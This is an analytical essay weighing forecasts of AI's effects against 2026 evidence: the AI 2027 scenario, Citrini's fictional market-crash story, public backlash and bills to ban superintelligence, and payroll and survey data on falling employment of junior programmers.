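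Each reviewer had to deal with twice as many pull requests, so the firm handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though he and his colleagues warn that this is a crude measure of quality. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the job of checking AI's work, but this firm gave up a good deal of human checking within a year because it had become the bottleneck.

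The firm in the study needed ten months, even though it was eager, put no limits on its spending on AI tools and employed people who already worked with software all day. In AI 2027, businesses have had Agent-3-mini for only about three months by October. But ten months is still far shorter than decades, and a typical office might need two or three years.

How long change stays slow depends partly on why other firms are slower to adopt AI. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) reports an estimate by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture that AI could already automate or assist 41% of work tasks. Fuller says only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, partly because companies don't train their staff, who use AI "like glorified Google". He thinks this is temporary and expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised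 agents arrive. Poor training is much easier to fix than an outdated law, so a long quiet period could end quickly.

### From job losses to a crash

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given the best-known warning of fast job losses. In 2025 he said that half of all junior office jobs might disappear within five years, or by 2030. The Harvard Gazette was still quoting this forecast unchanged in September 2026. Amodei sees new models before the public does, but he also sells them and gains if customers think the models can replace staff.

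Amodei's forecast covers jobs. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which Citrini Research and co-author Alap Shah published on 22 February 2026, adds a financial crisis. It is a fictional look back from 2028, when American unemployment is above 10% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen by 38%. Real share prices dipped in the days after publication, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called this possibly the first market fall "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

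In Citrini's scenario, the crash happens even though AI works well. In earlier waves of automation, people who lost their jobs could move to work that machines couldn't do. Fortune (2026) reports Citrini's argument that human intelligence has been the scarce input throughout modern economic history, and that AI makes it abundant. A laid-off accountant who retrains may find that AI can do the new job too. Citrini calls the result a "human intelligence displacement spiral" with "no natural brake".

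**Layoffs.** AI improves and companies need fewer office workers. This link requires AI to spread quickly, or at least managers to believe that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they had put to use. Four days after Citrini's story appeared, the payments company Block announced it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. Shah called this a "textbook example", according to *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?*, a newsletter article on the episode. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.

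Job cuts made in anticipation of AI take away incomes just as cuts made because of working AI do, but they are easier to reverse, because a company that finds it still needs the people has to hire again. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to research showing that AI reduces employment mostly through slower hiring, since firing people is expensive and loses their knowledge. When hiring slows, existing employees keep their salaries, which weakens every later step in the spiral.

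People without work spend less. In Citrini's story, consumer spending made up 70% of the economy, and machines don't buy restaurant meals or holidays. Citrini calls the AI's output "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate among households. The term is partly misleading, because whatever a company saves on wages still goes to somebody, whether as profit for shareholders, lower prices for customers or payments to AI suppliers. Spending still falls if the recipients save more of that money than the workers did, which is likely when most of it goes to wealthy shareholders. This fall in spending doesn't require AI to spread any further, but it does require people to lose jobs faster than they find new ones.

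White-collar salaries support the $13 trillion American mortgage market. Lenders consider white-collar borrowers safe because their work is steady and well paid, but in the story lenders begin to doubt even the best mortgages. If enough borrowers miss payments, banks lend less, house prices fall, and families who still have jobs cut back as well. For this to happen, many people with mortgages would have to lose their pay at about the same time, though no new technology would be needed. Amodei's forecast mainly concerns people at the start of their careers, few of whom own homes. The loss of half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 could do terrible harm to young graduates without causing a mortgage crisis.

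**More automation.** Falling sales squeeze profits, so companies buy more AI to cut costs and lay off more people. Of all the links, this one needs AI to spread fastest, because firms have to install it and save money with it while their sales are falling. Companies usually cut investment in a recession, but AI tools are cheap compared with salaries. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main coding tool reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, up from $42 nine months earlier. A struggling company could afford that, but it would have trouble spending months learning to use the tools during a crisis.

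The spiral has a brake if each round of job losses is smaller than the one before. Suppose that every 100 lost jobs lead to 100 × *r* more through lower spending and further automation. If *r* is below 1, the total is 100 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 125 jobs when *r* is 0.2 and 1,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue without limit. Citrini's claim that there is no natural brake implies that *r* is at least 1. That is a very strong claim, because each of the spiral's four links can weaken.

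Unemployment of 10% doesn't require anything so extreme. If remote jobs make up a fifth of American employment, the AI in AI 2027 takes over work equal to about 5% of all jobs. If none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise by nearly five points from the 4.1% that the Harvard Gazette reports. With an *r* of just 0.2, it would rise by six points, to slightly above 10%. AI 2027 avoids Citrini's unemployment rate only because most of its displaced workers don't end up unemployed.

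### Prices, new demand and policy

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarised the firm's complaint as "ignorance of macro fundamentals". Economists have several standard reasons to expect *r* to stay below 1.

When AI makes a service cheaper, customers have money left for other things, including work that people still do. The cheaper the AI, the larger this effect. Suppose a service costs $100, of which $60 is wages. If AI does the same work for $55, the worker loses the job and customers save at most $5. If AI does it for $6, customers save up to $54. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could benefit workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them, and that AI barely good enough to replace people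 would be the most harmful kind. The benefit also depends on enough competition to force companies to pass their savings on.

Lower prices can also increase demand for the product itself. If AI halves the labour in a piece of software and the price halves too, programmers keep their jobs if customers buy at least twice as much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen, because nearly all office work benefits from software and the amount in use has grown enormously since 1950. They accept that better machinery did reduce the number of farm workers, because people can only eat so much. The evidence from Demirer and colleagues is less encouraging, since the growing supply of apps had not led people to use new apps more. The study didn't cover demand from businesses, which may be stronger.

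Governments can replace some of the lost spending directly. Unemployment insurance pays without any new law, and Congress approved pandemic cheques within weeks in 2020. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, can cut interest rates, which makes new loans cheaper and encourages firms to invest. A displacement spiral would give it unusual freedom to cut, because weak spending and cheap AI would both hold prices down. But lower rates don't give a laid-off analyst a skill that AI lacks, a homeowner without an income can't easily refinance, and cheap credit also helps companies pay for automation.

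These brakes work best when job losses are slow enough for new work to appear and for officials to notice the problem. They mostly protect total spending, so people who lose their jobs could still be worse off for years. In 2026, the economists Doug Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner described four possible futures, ranging from a moderate boost to growth with few job losses to very fast growth with persistently high unemployment. According to the Harvard Gazette, they discuss a case in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time. For comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated many manufacturing towns. Elmendorf expects significant losses over the next couple of decades, but thinks most of those affected will find new work.

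### What each view expects in 2027

When members of the AI 2027 team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They would expect firms to keep hiring programmers and AI to be doing far less than a quarter of 2024's remote work. They also wouldn't expect a much better model released mid-year to visibly change employment by October.

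The unemployment rate will not show whether AI 2027 or the slow-change forecast is right, because both have it staying within its normal range. They differ on how much work AI will take over. Surveys of how many working hours involve AI, and of which tasks companies have stopped paying people to do, would test the forecasts much better.

Amodei gave no year-by-year path, so 2027 is a weak test of his forecast. If losses came at an even pace, about a fifth of entry-level office jobs would be gone by then, but his forecast is equally consistent with a slow start and faster losses later.

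The spiral requires more dramatic events in 2027, since Citrini's crisis is already severe in 2028. Companies would be laying off experienced, well-paid staff as well as hiring fewer graduates. Consumer spending would weaken while output kept growing, and borrowers with excellent credit records would start to miss mortgage payments. AI 2027 predicts none of this. Share prices fall in Citrini's version because the technology works, but in AI 2027 the White House is still pointing to a historic stock-market boom in August 2027.

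## The view that public opposition will constrain AI before superintelligence

In AI 2027, public anger does not affect any decision about OpenBrain until October 2027. Several writers expect the public to restrict AI companies sooner or more firmly than it does in the scenario.

People who hold this view have good reasons. Dislike of AI crosses party lines: 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited about its growing use, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Its harms are concentrated in particular places, where people can see and hear them. Jasmine Sun's *my week with the AI populists*, published by jasmi.news, describes Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about one data centre for every two square miles. The buildings are next to back gardens, schools and sports fields, and residents live with constant noise and high-voltage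 lines. The gains seem to go mostly to a few companies and their investors, so politicians can attack the industry without upsetting many of their own supporters. Democrats did so before the November 2026 midterm elections and won control of Congress, though Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) attributes more of that result to petrol prices, the Hormuz crisis and fatigue with Donald Trump.

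### McGuire, Sun and the LessWrong argument

Chris McGuire, who wrote the CFR essay on the coming backlash, expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it played no part in 2024. He cites two studies in which the abilities of the leading models doubled about every four months. At that rate, they would double about eight times between early 2026 and the election, making the models some 250 times more capable. By then, he argues, AI will have cost people their jobs, helped amateurs hack software or engineer viruses, and made it cheap for the government to monitor everyone, and voters won't put up with near-zero federal regulation once this affects them personally.

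McGuire thinks a "draconian pause" would be just as unsustainable, and says Americans won't accept their military losing its technological edge. He therefore predicts regulation, but a superintelligence project might well continue under it. He proposes, among other things, that the government test models for safety before companies deploy them, as it does with medicines. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, so such a test wouldn't apply to it unless the law also covered use inside the company.

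Sun focuses more on why people are angry. In *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), she defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is an elite political project that people should resist. AI populists believe that billionaires are forcing the technology on an unwilling public to cut jobs and watch the population. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful, so better products won't win them over. They include trade unionists, environmentalists, social conservatives and defenders of states' rights, most of whom had no interest in AI two years earlier.

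Sun told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 20th-century factory workers had a better way to respond to automation, because most belonged to unions that could bargain for safer work and for wages that rose with productivity. Few white-collar workers have a union, so their anger leads instead to protests against data centres, campaigns against artists who use AI, and sometimes violence, such as the attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Sun doubts that blocking data centres is a good way to make AI safer, but thinks people are using the only means they have. *AI populism's warning shots* predicts that the conflict will end peacefully only with a "grand bargain" that shares out the gains, unless a worse disaster distracts everyone.

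*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* disputes part of this account, questioning whether most people are forming a new worldview about AI. The disagreement is fairly small, because Sun also traces the anger to an older resentment of billionaires and technology companies. But if AI is only the current target of that resentment, people could turn their anger to something else before it leads to any laws about AI.

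One argument on the LessWrong forum is that anti-AI feeling can slow unsafe development without mass protests or a national ban. The three proposed mechanisms are a "cultural permission structure", "corporate lip service", and "legislative and regulatory friction".

Cultural permission means a hostile public makes it easier for people who already have leverage to use it. Newspaper investigations of big business helped President Theodore Roosevelt break up monopolies in the early 20th century. In AI 2027, whoever leaks the OpenBrain memo can likewise expect a sympathetic public.

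Lip service is the weakest of the three mechanisms, because a company gives up very little by making a promise. The argument for it is that activists, investors and regulators can later hold the company to what it said. The oil company ExxonMobil, for example, resisted for years publishing reports on its climate risks and gave in to investors in 2018.

Friction relies on the idea that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them. Public opposition helped to prevent the repeal of Obamacare and the extension of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Hostile city councils and state attorneys general could obstruct AI companies in the same way. Even when a measure fails, companies know that others may follow, so they may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

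The LessWrong post concedes that AI wasn't yet a prominent public issue, and recommends that safety advocates talk more about job losses and surveillance. One reader objected that many people who dislike AI also think superintelligence is a story companies tell to promote their products. Those people might oppose a data centre and still see no need for a law against superintelligence.

### The premises

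These writers disagree about how strong the constraint will be. For public opposition to slow the events of AI 2027, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Dislike of AI becomes salient enough to change how people vote.
2. Salient dislike becomes organised pressure behind particular demands.
3. The pressure reaches a lever that slows frontier research, the work on the most capable models.
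4. All this happens before superintelligence.

This argument can fail even if each of its four premises is likely. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 24% chance of holding, or 66% if each had a 90% chance. Cultural permission can avoid the need for some of the premises, because a whistleblower or a worried official can act before anyone has organised a movement.

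### From dislike to organised pressure

The midterms gave mixed evidence on how much voters care about AI. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that people in the same research put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Voters may therefore welcome restrictions on AI without rewarding anyone for passing them. That could be enough support for a measure that does little economic harm, such as a local building ban, but a politician would want more before voting for anything that hurt the economy.

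Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that he expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, making people more anxious about power bills and jobs. Job losses could quickly make AI a bigger political issue. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that this wouldn't take 10% unemployment. If 20,000 people in one industry lost their jobs and blamed AI, politicians in both parties would have reasons to publicise it. He thinks the reaction would be especially strong if young graduates lost their jobs, because so many voters have children who hope for office careers. If he is right, the one-point rise in unemployment in AI 2027 could cause far more political trouble than the scenario describes.

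Turning concern into common demands is harder. Sun calls the populist coalition "formidable yet fractured". After the midterms, Rogé Karma wrote in *The Atlantic* (quoted by Hot Air) that Democrats didn't agree on which problems to solve, let alone on a plan. Some wanted data centres to pay for their own electricity, others wanted to end their tax breaks, and a few wanted to stop building them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little in common among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence.

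The essay *Artificial Debates* replies that the groups don't have to unite by themselves. It expects an opportunistic political force to unite them behind a simple demand, "ban it", which is easier to sell than a careful retraining programme. It also argues that hardly anyone has made a positive case for AI, so a populist who asks why companies are building such a dangerous thing will get no good answer. The essay compares this with Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for 13 years even though many people liked drinking. But temperance campaigners had worked for decades to get that ban, so Prohibition is better evidence of how far such a movement can go than of how fast.

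A politician who takes up the cause can also turn it into a party issue. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, predicted that Democrats would campaign against AI over jobs while Republicans defended it. By October 2026, Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic* was describing such a realignment, which Trump's hostility to AI rules had helped to cement (quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech*, 2026). The split matters because Trump can veto laws until January 2029, and Democrats alone can't reach the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override him.

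Opposition has crossed party lines before. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that in 2025 all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in rejecting a federal ban on state AI laws. The vote supports the LessWrong claim about friction, since the senators could block a measure without agreeing on a new one.

### Products, building sites and internal research

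The most serious objection is that public pressure may restrict the AI that people encounter but not AI research. Leicht told ChinaTalk that if unemployment reached 10%, people would be upset that AI was suddenly everywhere and would want it out of their workplaces. Politicians would respond by restricting its deployment. People worried about their jobs would have no particular reason to object if companies kept using the same systems internally to build better ones.

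A government ban on Agent-3-mini might even give OpenBrain more computing power for its own work. The company could divert the 18% of its computing power that serves customers, an increase of up to 22% (18 ÷ 82). But it would lose the revenue from those customers, and investors might stop paying for new data centres. A ban on products could therefore speed up research for some months before slowing it, and the slowdown could come too late if superintelligence is only months away.

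Campaigns against data centres could affect AI research more directly, because progress in the scenario depends partly on growing computing power. A shortage of buildings would slow a laboratory down even if the protesters only cared about noise. But a ban on construction doesn't switch off existing chips, and a company short of computing power can limit its customers' use before its researchers'. It can also build elsewhere. Leicht mentions Australia, which could add a few gigawatts of capacity fairly quickly, and Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Cato also notes that 21 of the successful local measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

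One bill, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, does aim directly at research. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), it would also ban "AI building AI", which is what OpenBrain does throughout AI 2027. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar promised that people would keep ChatGPT, so the bill would restrict laboratories but leave a popular product on sale.

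The bill shows that politicians can identify the right thing to ban, but they would still have to pass it. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump has resisted much milder oversight. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act looks more likely to pass. It would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Auditors with access to internal models might catch Agent-4, though the act wouldn't stop research in general.

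Politicians could also satisfy the public with money. In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels sees Democrats, Republicans and technology companies converging on giving the public a stake in AI wealth. A stake might calm the anger that Sun describes, but it would also give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. Leicht opposes government stakes in AI developers for a similar reason: a government that depends on the income will make policy that suits those companies.

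### Whether there is enough time

Leicht expected most politicians to keep fairly quiet until the midterms, study the results and then feel obliged to act in 2027. The new Congress sits from January 2027, about eleven months before superintelligence arrives in the race ending. The election McGuire discusses, in November 2028, comes too late for either ending. If AI advances at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. In that case, the election might come first, but the winner wouldn't take office until January 2029. Campaigning starts much earlier, and several possible candidates had published AI plans by September 2026.

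The executive branch can move faster than Congress. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out that the Trump administration had publicly committed itself to leaving AI alone, then intervened dramatically when the hacking skills of a model called Mythos frightened officials. Leicht traced some of this to banks, which took their worries to the Treasury, and voters had little to do with it. He also thinks the resulting arrangements focus too much on hacking and would work badly against biological weapons. Within the scenario's timetable, the government is probably most likely to act in response to a sudden scare, but whoever happens to be involved at the time will then decide what it does.

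### Should safety advocates seek mass support?

People who want to prevent a dangerous superintelligence disagree about whether to encourage the backlash. Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement needs a stable demand, while useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be out of date. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the numbers stop falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Supporters may therefore celebrate the wrong things, such as a company keeping a powerful model for internal use, or drift towards easier causes like the environment and inequality.

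Leicht also fears that organised campaigning would damage existing support. The senators who defended state AI laws believed the public opposition was genuine. He argues that politicians would find it easier to ignore if critics could show that wealthy safety donors had paid for it. Radical protesters can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart. He would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as child protection or artists' copyright.

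Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that safety experts can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally themselves with larger groups of voters. He expects Congress to pass some AI legislation regardless, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape it. Leicht worries that other causes would push extinction risk out of a broad coalition, but a 2025 poll found that it already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, so safety advocates have less to lose than he suggests. They also have few supporters of their own to mobilise. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

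Both sides can cite events in 2026. The man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home had posted in the online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to answer for a connection with it, much as Leicht had feared. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who had long seen public persuasion as a distraction, met Sanders in February. Seven months later, Sanders introduced a bill that puts superintelligence ahead of water use or electricity prices. The meeting may not have caused this, but a populist politician had adopted the safety movement's central demand undiluted.

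## Is AI already reducing work for junior programmers?

Leicht expects job losses among young graduates to anger voters especially, and in AI 2027 those losses begin with junior software engineers. Their job market is "in turmoil" by late 2026, and by July 2027 companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. Real data up to mid-2026 also show fewer young people working as software developers and in other office jobs that AI can partly do. The drop comes mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners, and they have laid off few existing employees. Economists still disagree about how much of the drop is due to AI.

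### A 19% gap in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were clients from January 2021 through June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff, and the least exposed includes cleaners and plumbers.

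From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, exposed employment would have ended at 89, which is 19% below the 110 for the rest. Economists call this 19% gap a relative fall. It doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them, since about half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, such as home health care.

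The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a relative fall of 13%, and a later version gave 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19%, which came from a simpler measure. On that measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

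The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, shows that employment has fallen substantially among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among those slightly older, and grown among the rest.

But ADP's clients aren't typical employers. The sample contains very few firms with fewer than ten employees, and it overrepresents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2 percentage points in the survey, but 13 in the payroll records. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources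 agree closely, at 21 and 23 points. The payroll records may therefore exaggerate the problem for young Americans in general, but not by much for young programmers.

### The household survey and the disagreement about programmers

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) tracked employment up to June 2026 using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the official unemployment rate. They had three language models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the software that preceded chatbots to the AI agents of 2026. They then compared occupations whose scores had risen a lot with occupations that employed similar people but whose scores had risen less.

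Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI. A standard deviation here is 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the difference between the average office support job and the average computer job. Comparisons that end in 2025 show a fall of 3% to 5%, so the larger figure depends on the first two quarters of 2026. There was no such fall among older workers, and total employment in exposed occupations did not change significantly.

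The payroll records broadly show this, but the household survey differs on programmers. Office and administrative support jobs account for 42% of the estimated fall among young workers, with customer service representatives alone making up about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2%, even though their exposure rose the most. The fall is largest among young people without a degree, at about 10% per standard deviation. For young graduates the estimate is about 3%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

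Dominski and colleagues note that Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had found something similar in the household survey up to early 2025. Among the most exposed occupations, those with many graduates, such as software development, had grown, while those with few, such as customer service, had shrunk.

Different age groups probably explain part of the disagreement. The large fall in the payroll records is among developers aged 22 to 25, and adding people in their late twenties dilutes it. The household survey also reaches few young developers in any month, so its figures for them are noisy. Young employment in computer jobs could have fallen despite the 2% figure, because Dominski and colleagues adjusted for the education, age and other characteristics of each occupation's workers. A small contribution can mean that employment changed about as much as those characteristics would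 predict.

The best American evidence on programmers of all ages is *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto. They found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. A slowdown in the industries that employ coders did not explain the change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these occupations make up about 3.7% of the American workforce and that their employment growth rate has nearly halved.

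*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) cites a much larger figure, a 27.5% fall in programmer employment between 2023 and 2025. This probably refers to the official category "computer programmers", which is much narrower than the everyday meaning of the term. In 2019, the category had 430,000 workers, compared with 1.8 million software developers.

### Fewer beginners hired, few people laid off

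Unemployment figures show little sign of an effect from AI. In September 2026, the Harvard Gazette reported a national rate of 4.1%. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, cited by Dominski and colleagues, found no rise in unemployment among recent college graduates up to the summer of 2026.

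These figures can miss a fall in hiring, though. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If she takes a job in a café, she counts as employed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at hiring and departures separately. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as in others. Slower hiring explains almost the whole gap in young people's employment between the two groups. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the same pattern in résumés and job adverts. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors.

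There are some signs of layoffs among graduates. Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates rose by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of their occupation's exposure to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in exposed occupations also rose, so people were still getting these jobs while others lost them.

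Yu and Moon's interviews help explain why beginners have done worst. They spoke to eight South Korean students and recent graduates heading for software careers, and to six engineers with at least six years' experience. Companies used to give juniors small bug fixes and routine features, and the juniors learned the trade by doing them. Senior engineers now do much of this work with AI. Interviews with fourteen people from the researchers' own networks can't show how common this is, but they fit the American data, in which firms keep their experienced programmers and recruit fewer new ones.

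Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, suggest a related reason. AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but worse at what people learn from years of practice. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations that depend on written knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

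Junior jobs are also changing. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to identify the tasks in each advert and judge whether AI could greatly speed them up. From late 2023, the adverts contained less work that AI could greatly speed up. About half of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and about 40% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Both changes affected junior positions, so counting junior programmers doesn't show how their tasks are changing.

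In AI 2027, people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn very high pay by late 2026. The payroll records give little support for this, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. But their data leave out bonuses and shares, where a premium for the best engineers would probably appear first.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

ChatGPT's effect on junior programmers is hard to measure because other pressures on hiring were building when it was released. The Federal Reserve had started to raise interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies that had expanded rapidly during the pandemic began to cut back late that year. Hiring then slowed across the economy, which hurts young people most because they need a vacancy to get started, while older workers can stay in the jobs they have. Morgan Frank and colleagues found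 that the market for jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken early in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

The table shows how the estimated fall in young workers' employment changes when researchers allow for other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, in percentage points. Dominski and colleagues report the change per standard deviation of exposure, in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

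| Other possible cause | Test | Estimated fall before the test | Estimated fall after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Cuts at technology companies | Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms | 19.3 | 16.6 |
| Cuts in computer jobs | Dominski and colleagues leave out computer and mathematical occupations | 8.2 | 8.5 |
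| Trends in particular industries | Dominski and colleagues allow for the industries that employ each occupation | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Remote work | Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how often job adverts offer it | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| Remote work | Dominski and colleagues allow for how common it was and how much that changed | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Problems among educated workers in general | Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation | 17.9 | 9.1 |

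Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, and the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. However, the test may understate how much higher rates hurt office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods.

Pandemic over-hiring explains more of the fall in young workers' employment before ChatGPT's release than after it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that by mid-2020 employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points above its 2018–19 level, relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the pandemic boom by about November 2022, so the boom alone doesn't explain the other 17. But AI may not have caused all of those 17 points. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, with the fullest set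 of statistical controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier falls.

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Training a beginner is harder when colleagues are at home, and jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains about two thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. In data that Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler collected from job adverts and online professional profiles, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring nearly disappeared once they allowed for remote work. Dominski and colleagues found that at least half of the fall remained after allowing for it, though with less certainty.

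Adjusting for education halves the gap in the payroll records, from 18 points to 9. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have made young graduates less attractive to employers. Or AI may be doing the kind of work that graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Economists can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

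### Comparisons that could isolate AI

The tests in the table can account only for causes that researchers have thought of and can measure. To measure AI's effect, economists need a comparison in which little besides AI differs.

One option is to compare jobs within the same firm. If a company borrowed too much or hired too many people in 2021, all its departments should be affected, so a larger fall in its exposed jobs needs another explanation. The earlier estimates of 13% and 16% used this method. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data in 2026, the within-firm results still pointed to a fall in exposed jobs but varied more with the choice of sample and method. Even with this method, a problem that affected an exposed occupation at every firm would look like an effect of AI.

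Dominski and colleagues repeated their comparison for the years before ChatGPT and found a change of less than 1%, effectively zero. This makes a long-running decline unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a cause that started after 2022.

Studies of firms that adopt AI address the question more directly, but firms choose whether to adopt. A company that already planned to hire fewer juniors might buy AI tools for that reason. Other companies might stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, even if they don't use it yet. Such choices could partly explain Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's result.

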